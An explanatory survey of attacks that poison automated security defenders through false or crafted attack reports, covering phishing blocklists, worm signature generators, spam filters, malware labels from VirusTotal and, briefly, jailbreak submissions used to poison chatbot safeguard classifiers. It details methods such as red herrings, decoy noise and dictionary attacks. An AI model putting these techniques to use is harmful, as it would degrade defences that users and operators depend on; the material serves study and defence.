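# Poisoning automated defences through false attack reports

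## How automated defenders learn from attack reports

Many systems that block malicious email, websites and files depend on reports of earlier attacks. An attack report is anything that a person submits or a system collects as evidence of an attack, such as a file, a message, a network address, a prompt typed into a chatbot, or a written account of a break-in. An automated defender is a system that uses these reports to create blocking rules or update a classifier (a program that sorts items into malicious and harmless), with little or no human review. One person's report can then protect everyone who relies on the same defender, but anyone who can file a report also gains some influence over what the defender blocks next. An attacker poisons a defender by using this influence to corrupt what it learns from, so that it later makes wrong decisions.

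Researchers have studied the problem in programs that write detection patterns for computer worms, in the threat feeds that organisations use to exchange lists of bad addresses, and in the safeguard classifiers that screen what people type into chatbots. These systems are built quite differently, but they learn from attack reports through much the same loop.

### From report to rule

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, described that loop for worms and spam. An initial classifier sorts unlabelled samples into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool, and a learner compares the two to produce a classifier for routine use. With deployment added, the loop has four steps: a report arrives, the defender accepts and labels it, the learner produces a rule or classifier, and the defender deploys it.

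Belgium's national shield against phishing (fake messages and sites that steal passwords or bank details) is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose a woman in Ghent receives an email about an unpaid parcel fee, with a link to a domain that imitates the postal service. She reports the email by forwarding it to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. The Centre's *Phishing messages surge* (2025) puts the year's total at nearly 10 million forwarded messages.

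Admission and labelling come next. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *44% of Belgians forward phishing messages to suspicious@safeonweb.be* (2025), software extracts the links from the message, including any in screenshots and QR codes, and analyses them. The verdict from this analysis serves as the label. A site goes on the list only if the evaluation marks it as completely "dangerous", according to the centre's earlier *14 million clicks to suspicious websites avoided in Belgium*. The centre, which operates the system, also says that no genuine website is listed by mistake, but it gives no error rate.

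A defender needs an initial classifier to label the samples from which it builds a new one. Newsome and colleagues explain that the initial classifier is usually too slow, too expensive or too inaccurate for general use. For example, monitoring software can tell very accurately whether a piece of network traffic exploits a flaw in a server, but it slows the server down badly. Having a person sort email is also expensive. The defender therefore uses the initial classifier on a few samples and a faster, less expensive rule on the rest.

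In the Belgian case, the rule is one more line in a list of domains. Other defenders generalise much further from each report. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a set of AI agents that start from a single phishing address and write rules to catch the whole campaign behind it. In tests, those rules found 77,391 web addresses that were missing from the original data, about 751 per campaign, and 80.5 per cent of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. The rules raised no false alarms when checked against top-ranking websites, but this is an easy test, because a broad rule is more likely to catch a small honest site that happens to share a server or page template with the fraud.

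The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium sends its list to internet providers and to Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft SmartScreen, which browsers use to decide whether to show a warning. When the next recipient of the parcel email clicks the link, his provider checks the domain against the list and redirects him to a warning page. The centre counted 200 million of these redirects in 2025.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) passes alerts about malicious sites to telecoms companies through the Share and Defend scheme. Computer Weekly's *BT has now blocked over a billion clicks to malicious websites* reports that each company can choose what to block based on its own risk analysis. Sims, in *Government's Share and Defend service disrupts online crime*, describes the blocking as automatic, even for links that members of the public have reported. Both accounts can be right, since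 a company may choose its categories once and never review individual entries.

The loop then repeats. Newsome and colleagues assume that the learner keeps its old samples, so if it has ten and receives ten more, it trains on all twenty. If it discarded the old ones, an attacker could prevent it from ever converging on a correct classifier. But keeping them means that a bad sample can affect every later version of the classifier.

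### Why people automate this

Oest and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages over a year and found that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. In their data, anti-phishing organisations detected an attack an average of nine hours after the first victim's visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later, when about three quarters of the campaign was over.

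Some newer measurements give even shorter lives. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 domain registrars, and they stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains left unreported. The complaints made little difference, and one explanation the study offers is that the registrars already subscribed to abuse feeds and acted on those. One blocklist can lag behind another by longer than an attack lasts. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared blocklists with that of the APWG, an anti-phishing industry group, and found that two of the faster ones, PhishStats and Malware-filter, listed the same domains a median of 2.3 and 3.7 days later.

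Longer reports also take a lot of labour to use. When a security company publishes an account of a new attack campaign, a senior engineer has to read it, pull out the useful clues, match them to known techniques, write detection queries and tune out the false alarms. In *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026) say this takes two to ten engineer-days for a single high-quality report, and conclude that most new reports never become a running detection. They cite no measurement for the figure, so it is best read as an informed estimate. Meanwhile, the simplest clues go stale because attackers often change the network addresses, domains and file hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file) within 48 hours of publication.

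The number of reports also makes it impractical to read each one by hand. *Phishing scams double in Belgium with thousands of cases reported daily* (The Brussels Times, 2026) says the Belgian centre counted more than 3.6 million cases of phishing between January and March 2026, or more than 40,000 a day. At one minute per case, reviewing a day's cases would take more than eighty analysts a full working day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has observed this rise since September 2026, with attackers becoming faster and more persistent while their costs fall.

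### Two error rates

A defender's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as attacks, and its false negative rate is the share of real attacks that it lets through.

A filter might check 10,000 domains in a day, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are phishing. If it flags 99 of the harmless domains, its false positive rate is 1 per cent. If it misses 20 of the phishing domains, its false negative rate is 20 per cent. Even with a false positive rate of only 1 per cent, more than half of the filter's 179 warnings that day are for harmless domains, because harmless domains far outnumber phishing ones.

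An overall error rate can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 50 of the harmless domains belong to customers of one small web host, and a poisoned rule makes the filter block all 50, which it used to pass. The overall false positive rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent, but for that host's customers it is 100 per cent. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attack the classifiers that screen chatbot prompts. They expect a poisoner to exploit this weakness, because the narrower the target, the less likely the operator is to notice.

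### Poisoning, evasion and flooding

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which an attacker disguises one input so that an already trained defender misjudges it. The taxonomy that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published as *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, separates them by time. Poisoning happens while a model is in training, evasion after it has gone into service. A fraudster who shows the Belgian centre's scanner a blank page, and everyone else the fake parcel form, is evading. What the defender has learned stays as it was. If he gets an honest shop's domain onto the list instead, he has changed how the defender will treat every later visitor to that shop, and that is poisoning. (A list of domains "learns" only in a loose sense, and NIST has trained models in mind. The logic carries over because in both cases an earlier input alters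 later decisions.)

Flooding targets human analysts and may leave the rules sound. An attacker sends so many plausible false reports that analysts cannot find the real ones, or they stop trusting the alerts.

One attack can open the way to another. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) trace evasion, flooding and poisoning through a pipeline that gathers threat information from social media and other public text. A fake message first has to evade the classifier that decides whether a text concerns security, so the other two attacks depend on evasion. If enough fakes pass, they flood the analysts' dashboard. Any that the analysts approve can enter the data for the next round of training and poison it. Shafee and colleagues rank poisoning as the most demanding of the three because it takes persistence and a varied supply of fakes good enough to fool both people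 and software. They use "false positive" to mean a fake text that the classifier accepts as security news, so their rates are not comparable with the rate at which a filter blocks honest websites.

### The attacker's goals and reach

A poisoner wants the defence either to block harmless use or to let real attacks through. These goals roughly match what NIST calls availability attacks, which disrupt other people's access to a service, and integrity attacks, which make a system fail at its purpose.

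An attacker may simply want to block harmless requests. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company whose name sets off a chatbot's safeguard, so that ordinary questions mentioning it get no reply. Blocking can also help real attacks get through, because an operator who faces too many false alarms may raise the threshold for flagging.

Creating a gap takes more planning, because the attacker has to be able to use it later. One method is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that appears only when a chosen feature is present. According to NIST's taxonomy, a backdoor attack requires influence over some of the training data, to plant the weakness, and over the later input, to trigger it. More simply, the parcel fraudster could try to make the rule depend on some detail of this week's pages, then drop that detail next week.

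Someone who only files reports has limited means to pursue these ambitions. The woman in Ghent chooses what to forward, but she does not decide whether the domain is malicious or help collect the legitimate sites with which a learner might compare it. Huang and colleagues build the same limits into their study. Their attacker can submit and reword jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model give help it should refuse), but a separate judge model must still classify each one as harmful and true to its original aim. The attacker cannot change the harmless training data or the labels. NIST's taxonomy would describe this attacker as having some training data control under a label limit, and it calls attacks that work within that limit clean-label poisoning.

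These limits are typical but not universal. Where users vote on what counts as spam, the reporter also supplies the label. Newsome and colleagues allow for an attacker who gets samples into the innocuous pool, for instance by sending traffic that the initial classifier labels as normal. Designers should therefore check who can write to each input rather than assume the limits hold.

### Three kinds of poisoned report

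Poisoned reports differ in what is false about them, and the difference matters because it decides which check could catch them.

A *crafted attack* is a real attack to which the attacker has added misleading features. The worm infects machines or the phishing page steals passwords, so the label "malicious" is correct. The added features have nothing to do with the harm, but the attacker hopes the learner will rely on them. Suppose the parcel fraudster copies a page layout that many small shops use. A learner that treats the layout as a sign of fraud will block the shops, and one that comes to require it will miss his next page, which leaves it out. Newsome and colleagues call such an adversary *delusive* and stress that perfect labelling does not prevent the attack.

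A *false label* marks a harmless item as malicious. The system may have accepted the report without checking it, or the attacker may have tricked the initial classifier. For example, if the classifier treats any computer that opens many connections as suspicious, the attacker can send innocent traffic from a computer that does so. Better labelling helps. Newsome and colleagues point out that a sound initial classifier, one that checks whether a sample takes over a program, keeps harmless samples out of the suspicious pool.

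An *invented account* describes an attack that never happened. The defender has to find out whether the events took place, with only a text to start from and no file to run or page to visit. Shafee and colleagues mention people on web forums who claim large data breaches and offer stolen records that turn out to be fake or repackaged from old leaks. News media and threat feeds often repeat the claim before anyone has verified it. An invented account can also attach a false label to a real, innocent domain by naming it.

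The report's content on arrival is what matters. In the pipeline that Huang and colleagues attack, a working jailbreak can lead the system to generate harmless text labelled "unsafe" several stages later. The submission is still a crafted attack, and checking it on arrival would reveal a real jailbreak.

A mistaken report can do the same harm as a malicious one. Suppose the woman in Ghent forwards a genuine message from her bank because it looked odd. If the analysis misses the mistake, the bank's domain goes onto the list, and its customers are affected whatever her intent. Only a deliberate false report counts as poisoning, however. Newsome and colleagues distinguish training data from an indifferent source, such as nature, from data supplied by a malicious teacher. Honest errors are not chosen for their effect, though a clumsy mailing by a bank might produce thousands at once, while a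 poisoner picks the error that does the most damage. A learner that copes with random mistakes may therefore fail against chosen ones. The defender seldom knows the motive, so the same check on the bank's domain has to serve for both.

A true report sent to provoke an overreaction is harder to classify. Suppose somebody finds a phishing page on a platform that hosts ten thousand small shops and reports it, hoping that the defender will block the whole platform. The page is real, the label is correct and the reporter has altered nothing. The report is malicious, but it falls outside the three kinds because the fault lies in a rule that blocks more than the evidence justifies. If the reporter had planted the page himself, it would be a crafted attack, with the shared domain as its misleading feature. In both cases, the Belgian standard would keep the platform off the list, because a platform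 with one bad page is not completely dangerous, but the phishing page would remain accessible.

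## Crafted attack samples and the rules learned from them

The practical study of crafted attacks grew out of efforts to stop computer worms, programs that copy themselves between vulnerable machines without human help. In the early 2000s, security experts wrote worm signatures by hand, usually hours or days after an outbreak began. A signature is a pattern, often a set of byte strings, that marks an item as an attack. Researchers built several systems to save that time by searching suspicious traffic for a single long string common to all of it. This approach fails against polymorphic worms, which encrypt and rearrange themselves differently in every copy, so the copies share no long string.

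### Polygraph and its two pools

In 2005, Newsome, Karp and Song showed how to write signatures for polymorphic worms in *Polygraph*. Even a polymorphic worm cannot vary everything, because it has to exploit a particular flaw in a server program. It usually needs certain protocol keywords to reach the faulty code and a particular memory address to take control. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that, for nearly all of them, any successful attack had to contain some fixed bytes. Each fixed string may be only two or three bytes long and appear in harmless traffic by chance, but few harmless messages contain all of them.

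Polygraph's initial classifier, a flow classifier, puts each recorded network flow (the data sent over one connection) into a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool. Polygraph then collects tokens, the byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool, and combines them into a signature.

A conjunction signature lists every token that all the suspicious samples share, and it flags only flows that contain every token on the list. A stricter version also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score, which is higher the more often the token occurs in the suspicious pool compared with the innocuous one. It flags a flow when the scores of the tokens in that flow add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph chooses the threshold that misses the fewest suspicious samples while keeping false positives in the innocuous pool below a limit set by the operator.

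In a test with a worm that exploits the Apache web server, Polygraph needed only three samples to produce a conjunction signature that caught every later copy. The signature flagged 0.0024 per cent of ordinary web requests, or about three of the 125,301 in the test. Matching on the longest single string shared by the worm's copies would have flagged 92.5 per cent of the ordinary requests, because that string was part of the standard wording of a web request.

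Newsome and colleagues expected the flow classifier to make mistakes, so they also mixed harmless traffic into the suspicious pool. The conjunction signatures still caught the worm at every noise level they tried, up to 91 per cent, and the Bayes signatures caught it until noise passed 80 per cent. But the researchers picked the harmless flows at random, which an attacker would not do.

They also tested one deliberate attack, in which the worm fills each of its roughly 900 free bytes with one of only two values, so that its copies share many strings by coincidence. They trained Polygraph on between 2 and 50 such copies and counted how many of another 1,000 it missed. The conjunction signatures needed more samples than before to become general enough, while the Bayes signatures remained effective. They also discussed red herrings and the poisoning of the innocuous pool, but ran no experiments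 on them. Three 2006 papers took deliberate attacks on Polygraph and similar systems much further.

### Correct labels, misleading samples

In one of the three, *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues attacked their own system. They assumed at first, in the system's favour, that every label was correct, so the suspicious pool held only worms and the innocuous pool held only harmless traffic. They described two kinds of attack that work even under this assumption.

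In a red herring attack, the attacker adds spurious features to real attacks so that the learner includes them in its rule. He then evades the rule by leaving those features out. In an inseparability attack, he gives his attacks features that also occur in the innocuous pool, chosen so that any rule the learner could write will either flag a lot of harmless traffic or miss a lot of attacks.

The randomised red herring attack shows how much damage a conjunction learner can suffer. The attacker picks α spurious features and includes each one in any given copy of the worm with probability p. The learner has seen s copies. A spurious feature enters the signature only if all s copies happened to contain it, which has probability p^s, so the signature picks up α × p^s spurious features on average. The next copy matches only if it contains every one of them. The expected false negative rate is therefore

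F(s) = 1 − p^(α p^s).

The attacker needs an intermediate value of p. If p is low, hardly any spurious features survive into the signature. If it is very high, many survive, but the next copy probably has them all and gets caught. The logarithm of the matching probability is α × p^s × ln p, and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives s × ln p = −1, or p = e^(−1/s). At that value p^s equals 1/e, so F = 1 − e^(−α/(e s)).

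With 400 spurious features and 100 samples, the best p is about 0.990. The signature then includes about 147 spurious features and misses about 77 per cent of new copies. With 1,000 samples, the best p is about 0.999. The signature includes about as many spurious features, but each copy is so likely to have them all that only 14 per cent escape. In the simplified formula, the worst miss rate depends only on the ratio of α to s, so an attacker who doubles the number of spurious features can keep that rate the same against twice as many samples.

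The attacker cannot get both results in one attack, because he must fix p before releasing the worm. A worm tuned for 1,000 samples would escape about 30 per cent of the time after the first 100, rather than 77 per cent. The derivation also treats the average number of surviving features as the actual number, but correcting this changes the 77 per cent figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

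Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit against a small web server. They trained Polygraph on varying numbers of samples and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The share it missed was close to what the formula predicted. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, and the 400 features fit in that padding, so the attack did not make the worm larger.

A dropped red herring is more damaging but harder to run. The attacker includes all 400 features in every copy until the defender deploys a signature, then leaves one out. The signature misses every copy until the learner receives a new sample and removes that feature from the list. The attacker then leaves out another. He has to notice each new signature, but he loses little by reacting late.

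The same paper modelled the effect of such delays on an outbreak of a worm that scans internet addresses at random, with a million vulnerable machines and a learner that watches 1,000 addresses. The worm initially infects about 1,000 machines for every sample that reaches the learner. If five samples are enough for a correct signature, the defence stops an ordinary polymorphic worm at 4,990 machines, or 0.5 per cent. A worm that uses dropped red herrings reaches 330,000 machines, or 33 per cent, and one that uses randomised red herrings reaches 305,000. The model assumes that every new signature reaches every machine instantly, which favours the defender, so a real outbreak of such a worm could well go further.

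Hamsa, a rival signature generator, resists red herrings better because it stops adding tokens to a conjunction once the false positive rate is low enough, which leaves less room for the attacker's features. With 400 features, each present with probability 0.995, it missed 5 per cent of worms after 100 samples, compared with 70 per cent for Polygraph. Polygraph's Bayes signatures also resist red herrings, since their threshold depends on the innocuous pool. Spurious features that never occur in that pool raise the worm's score without moving the threshold, so a copy that omits them still scores high enough on its fixed bytes.

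### Making attacks inseparable from harmless traffic

Newsome and colleagues therefore proposed the correlated outlier attack, an inseparability attack against the Bayes learner. It uses features that tend to occur together in a small part of normal traffic. Each worm contains only a few of them, while some harmless requests contain the full set.

Suppose ten such features each appear in 5 per cent of normal requests, and every worm contains three of them at random. Each feature then appears in 30 per cent of worms, six times its normal rate, so the learner multiplies the evidence against a flow by six for each one it finds. A harmless request with all ten gets a factor of 6^10, while a worm gets 6^3 times whatever its fixed bytes contribute. For the worm to score higher, its fixed bytes would have to contribute more than 6^7, or about 280,000, which means occurring in fewer than one in 280,000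 normal flows. In Polygraph's tests, the most distinctive string in the Apache worm occurred in about one in 12,500.

No threshold then works, because one low enough to catch the worm also blocks the harmless requests that contain all ten features, and one high enough to pass those requests misses every worm. More samples do not help, because they have the same make-up as the old ones. The operator must either let the worm through or block a type of harmless request that the attacker selected.

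The attacker has to guess how often his chosen features occur in a pool he cannot see. The calculations in *Paragraph* leave a wide margin for error, and he can improve his chances by getting prepared samples into either pool. But *Paragraph* supports the attack with this analysis and did not run it against a working system.

### Noise chosen by an attacker

A second 2006 paper, *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, questioned Polygraph's reported tolerance of 80 per cent noise. In their attack, a decoy flow to the same target accompanies every copy of the worm. The decoy resembles the worm but lacks the bytes that exploit the server, so it does no harm. Many flow classifiers judge a flow by its source or destination. A classifier that flags everything sent by a machine that has been scanning the network, for example, would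 put both the worm and the decoy into the suspicious pool.

Polygraph normally separates worms from noise by clustering. It starts with each flow in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair whose shared tokens are rarest in normal traffic. Each decoy shares a few random strings with the worm copy it accompanies and no other. Those strings are likely to be rarer than the worm's fixed bytes, so Polygraph tends to merge each worm copy with its own decoy. The resulting signature describes that pair and matches no later copy of the worm.

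To attack Bayes signatures, the attacker instead gives the decoys many overlapping fragments of a string that is fairly common in harmless traffic. The learner scores each fragment as a separate token, so a harmless message that contains the whole string receives all of their scores. The decoys thus produce the inseparability that *Paragraph* had described.

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. They ran the attack repeatedly with five worm copies in the pool, and counted a Bayes signature as useless if catching the worm meant flagging more than 1 per cent of innocuous traffic. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, and the ranges cover two choices of string.

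| Signature type | One decoy per worm (50% noise) | Two decoys per worm (67% noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 65–73% | 89–95% |
| Ordered tokens | 40–60% | 73–90% |
| Bayes | 90–100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 20–44% | 62–85% |

The bottom row matters most, because the Polygraph paper recommends generating all three types and using whichever makes the fewest errors. At 50 per cent noise, Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in more than half of the runs. Defeating the whole system most of the time took two decoys per worm, or about 67 per cent noise, which is still well below the 80 per cent of random noise that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate.

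A reliable initial classifier would stop the decoy attack. A decoy never takes control of the server program, so a server monitor would keep it out of the suspicious pool. The monitor would not stop red herrings, because a worm with spurious features does take over the server and belongs in the pool. Of the three kinds of poisoned report, the decoy is a sample with a false label, and the red herring worm is a crafted attack.

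Perdisci and colleagues doubted that monitoring was a complete answer. They considered the monitors available at the time largely limited to worms that attack applications, and ineffective against those that attack the operating system. Most signature generators also relied on classifiers that analysed only network traffic. These classifiers are easier to install because they do not have to run the vulnerable software.

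### Turning the defence against normal traffic

An attacker with no worm to protect may want the defender's filters to block harmless traffic, cutting users off from the services they need. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, named this the allergy attack and argued that it was potentially more serious than the poor performance of signatures against polymorphic worms.

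*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, summarises how the attack works against Autograph, an earlier signature generator. The attacking machine first does something that makes Autograph treat it as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph learns patterns from this traffic and blocks them, which also blocks legitimate requests that contain the same patterns. Here the label is false, since nothing in the traffic is an attack.

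Some researchers replied that the defence lacked a check. Before deploying a signature, the defender could test it on a stored collection of normal traffic (a corpus) and discard it if it matched too much of that traffic. Polygraph's innocuous pool already serves this purpose.

In 2007, Chung and Mok presented two more advanced attacks that a corpus test cannot stop if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they said are common in practice. In their analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, both of which use such a test, the attacks blocked between 10 and 100 per cent of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

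A harmful signature could pass the test in two ways. Normal traffic changes, so a corpus recorded last month lacks the new product names and news topics that will fill next week's requests. A signature that matches one of these would show no false positives in the test. Traffic is also varied, so if the operator tolerates false positives in 1 per cent of the corpus, a signature can block every request to a site that accounts for half a per cent of the corpus and still pass.

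A fresher corpus would help with the first of these weaknesses but create another, because an attacker who has just written a worm could slip matching samples into it. Newsome and colleagues had recommended an innocuous pool about a month old to prevent this. In a later paper, they pointed out that a patient attacker can plant spurious features in the pool before he has a worm, then use them when he finds a flaw to exploit. A defender who keeps the pool old therefore gives up coverage of current traffic and gets only partial protection in return.

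The corpus test is still worth running because it catches signatures that would block a large share of the recorded traffic. But Chung and Mok's results show that passing it is weak evidence of safety when an attacker has helped to choose the signature. The defender needs to know what the signature will match in future, especially for small groups of users.

### Spam filled with ordinary words

Newsome and colleagues had suggested that spammers could use the correlated outlier attack on spam filters. A spammer might, for instance, add the typical wording of a job offer to spam so that the filter learns to block real offers. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues tested a related idea on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

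The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the victim always trains the filter on the attacker's emails as spam, which is the correct label. SpamBayes scores each word from 0 to 1 by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a message to classify it as legitimate, spam or "unsure".

Suppose a filter has been trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw spam score is about 0.09. If the victim then trains the filter on 101 more spam messages that all contain the word, the score rises to about 0.68. In a dictionary attack, the spammer does this to tens of thousands of ordinary words at once, so legitimate mail that uses those words starts to look like spam.

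Nelson and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails. They compared attacks using a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words with attacks using the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on at that error rate. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

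The figure of 1 per cent can be misleading because the attack messages are enormous. At 204 messages, or 2 per cent, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. A limit on message length, or on how many different words a message contains, might expose the attack. The researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks but did not test this.

A focused attack needs fewer words because it aims to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills his spam with words he expects that message to contain. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen emails, with 5,000 messages in the training set and 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. Guesses this accurate seem realistic, because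 bids often follow a template and name predictable companies and products.

The focused attack is also harder to notice. In a preliminary test, rejecting training messages that worsened accuracy on known mail caught every dictionary attack email. It failed against focused attack emails, because their effect appears only when the target message arrives. Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the training mail, the filter marked almost all real spam as "unsure", which the user would have to sort by hand.

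### How many mistakes a learner must make

Each of these attacks exploits details of a particular system, but no learner can completely escape such attacks if it relies on patterns that the attacker can imitate. Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved this in 2008 in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*.

Their model assumes that the correct signature consists of n critical tokens, all of which an attack must contain. For each critical token, the attacker can arrange a set of r tokens, including the real one, that the learner cannot tell apart. They call this a reflecting set. The learner therefore faces r^n possible signatures. It receives samples one at a time, predicts whether each is malicious, learns the right answer and updates its rule.

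For any deterministic learner, some sequence of samples forces at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of critical tokens in the true signature and r is the number of candidates for each. The attacker sends a sample that contains half of the candidates for one token and everything needed for the others. Whether the learner answers "malicious" or "harmless", some possible true signature makes it wrong, and the correction rules out only half of the candidates. Identifying each token therefore takes log₂ r such rounds. A learner that makes random choices still makes at least half as many mistakes on average.

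With 4 critical tokens (n) and 16 candidates for each (r), there are 65,536 possible signatures and the minimum is 16 mistakes. The Winnow algorithm comes fairly close to this minimum, at about n(log r + log n), or 24 mistakes. The bound is therefore a small problem for a defender that can tolerate about two dozen errors. However, a fast worm can infect thousands of machines while the defender is making those errors, as the simulation in *Paragraph* showed.

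The number of errors an attacker can force rises sharply if the operator refuses one type of error. A learner that must make fewer than t false positives can be forced into at least (n − t)(r − 1) missed attacks. If it may make none, it has to wait until it is certain, and the attacker can leave out one decoy token at a time, which is the general form of the dropped red herring. In the example, this leads to 60 missed attacks.

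The learner does even worse when it must avoid missing attacks. If it is allowed fewer than t false negatives, the attacker can force at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false positives. A learner that must not miss any attack has to flag every combination that might be the real one, so in the example the attacker can cause 65,535 false positives. The difference arises because a malicious sample reveals much more than a harmless one. A malicious sample must contain all the critical tokens, whereas a harmless sample rules out only the combinations it contains.

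These results depend on several assumptions, most of which favour the defender. Every label is correct, the learner can use any kind of rule, and it receives the correct label after each prediction. The correct signature also stays fixed, which is why the learner eventually finds it. Venkataraman and colleagues note that without such conditions it might never find it. The attacker must know which features and type of algorithm the defender uses, though not the algorithm's exact settings, and must be able to build the reflecting sets. The researchers argue that an attacker could build these sets for the signature generators of the time, but the theorem does not establish this for any particular system.

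The bound weakens when real attacks look very different from normal traffic, provided the learner only has to be right about attacks and the harmless messages people regularly send. It can then ignore strange combinations produced only to confuse it. Venkataraman and colleagues define an overlap ratio d, the fraction of the critical tokens that occur together in normal traffic. For learners that add up weighted features, as a Bayes signature does, the minimum number of mistakes for deterministic algorithms falls to the logarithm of r to base 1/d. With 16 candidates per token (r = 16) and half of the critical tokens overlapping (d = 1/2), that is 4 mistakes, however many tokens the signature has. A lower minimum allows for a good learner but does not guarantee one, and it still assumes few or no mislabelled samples.

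Another defence is to derive the signature from the flaw in the program that the sample exploits. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues do this in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, so that the signature covers every way of exploiting that flaw. Newsome and colleagues recommended research in the same direction, since a system that tracks which bytes cause the takeover will leave out of the signature any bytes that have no effect on it, however many the attacker adds. But the defender has to run and analyse the vulnerable program, which takes more work than recording traffic at a gateway. Spam filters have no equivalent program to analyse, because a message is spam only if its recipient does not want it.

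## False labels from shared malware samples and user votes

Most of the attacks on worm signatures and spam filters used correctly labelled samples. Malware detection is especially vulnerable to false labels, because many classifiers are trained on labels from a service where anyone can upload a file.

### From many verdicts to one label

VirusTotal, which Google owns, checks each submission with more than 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists and displays every verdict separately, according to its *How it works* page. It also sends the results to the companies that supply the scanners, and they use them to improve their products. Paying customers can search the stored files and obtain samples for study.

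VirusTotal reports how many scanners flagged a file, such as 34 of 72, and leaves users to decide whether the file is malicious. People who need training labels usually set a threshold. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends calling an app malware if at least four scanners flag it. *EMBER2024* (2025), another malware dataset, requires five. It treats a file as harmless only if no scanner flags it in a new scan at least 30 days after the first upload, which gives scanners time to start detecting new malware.

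There is no standard threshold for how many VirusTotal scanners must flag an app before researchers label it malware. *Maat* (2020) criticised researchers for choosing a threshold by intuition, and warned that the best value changes whenever VirusTotal adds or removes scanners. The choice also affects a classifier's measured performance. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), one classifier scored 0.84 out of 1 on an existing Android dataset, averaged over time. Its score fell to 0.79 when the researchers collected the malware again with a threshold of four, and to 0.68 with a threshold of two.

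The verdicts on VirusTotal may be stricter than the ones customers see. VirusTotal says antivirus companies often give it specially configured scanners, with unfinished signatures or stronger heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting unfamiliar malware). A company may accept more false alarms there than on its customers' computers, but someone who labels training files by counting detections gives those verdicts full weight.

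### How one error becomes four

Counting detections works well if the scanners make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten scanners each wrongly flag 1 in 100 harmless files, and a trainer requires four detections. If the errors are independent, only about two harmless files in a million reach the threshold. If three of the scanners copy a fourth, every mistake by the fourth produces four detections. About 1 harmless file in 100 is then labelled malicious, roughly 5,000 times as many as when the errors are independent.

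Copying can also happen in stages. Suppose scanner A wrongly flags a bakery's ordering app. Company B trusts A and adds its own detection. Companies C and D have automated systems that flag anything two other scanners have flagged, so they flag the app too. The app now has four detections, although nobody has examined it. If A later corrects its mistake, the other three detections remain, and each of those companies can point to the other two as evidence.

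*EMBER2024* tries to prevent this by counting only scanners from companies with no known relationship, such as a licensed engine, an acquisition or a public data-sharing agreement. This cannot exclude a company that quietly follows its rivals' verdicts on VirusTotal. *AndroTruth* (2025) found a similar weakness in malware family labels, where combining several scanners' answers preserves any mistake they share.

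In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicly demonstrated that antivirus companies copy each other's detections. It took the idea from a German computer magazine, which had created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on its research blog, Securelist. Ten days after Kaspersky began uploading the files, as many as 14 other companies also flagged the ten with false detections.

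The copying was less uniform than the figure of 14 suggests. ESET, a rival antivirus company, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several of those companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Another had called them just "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics probably caused some of the detections. Results for the ten files it had not falsely flagged could have shown how many, but its article doesn't give them.

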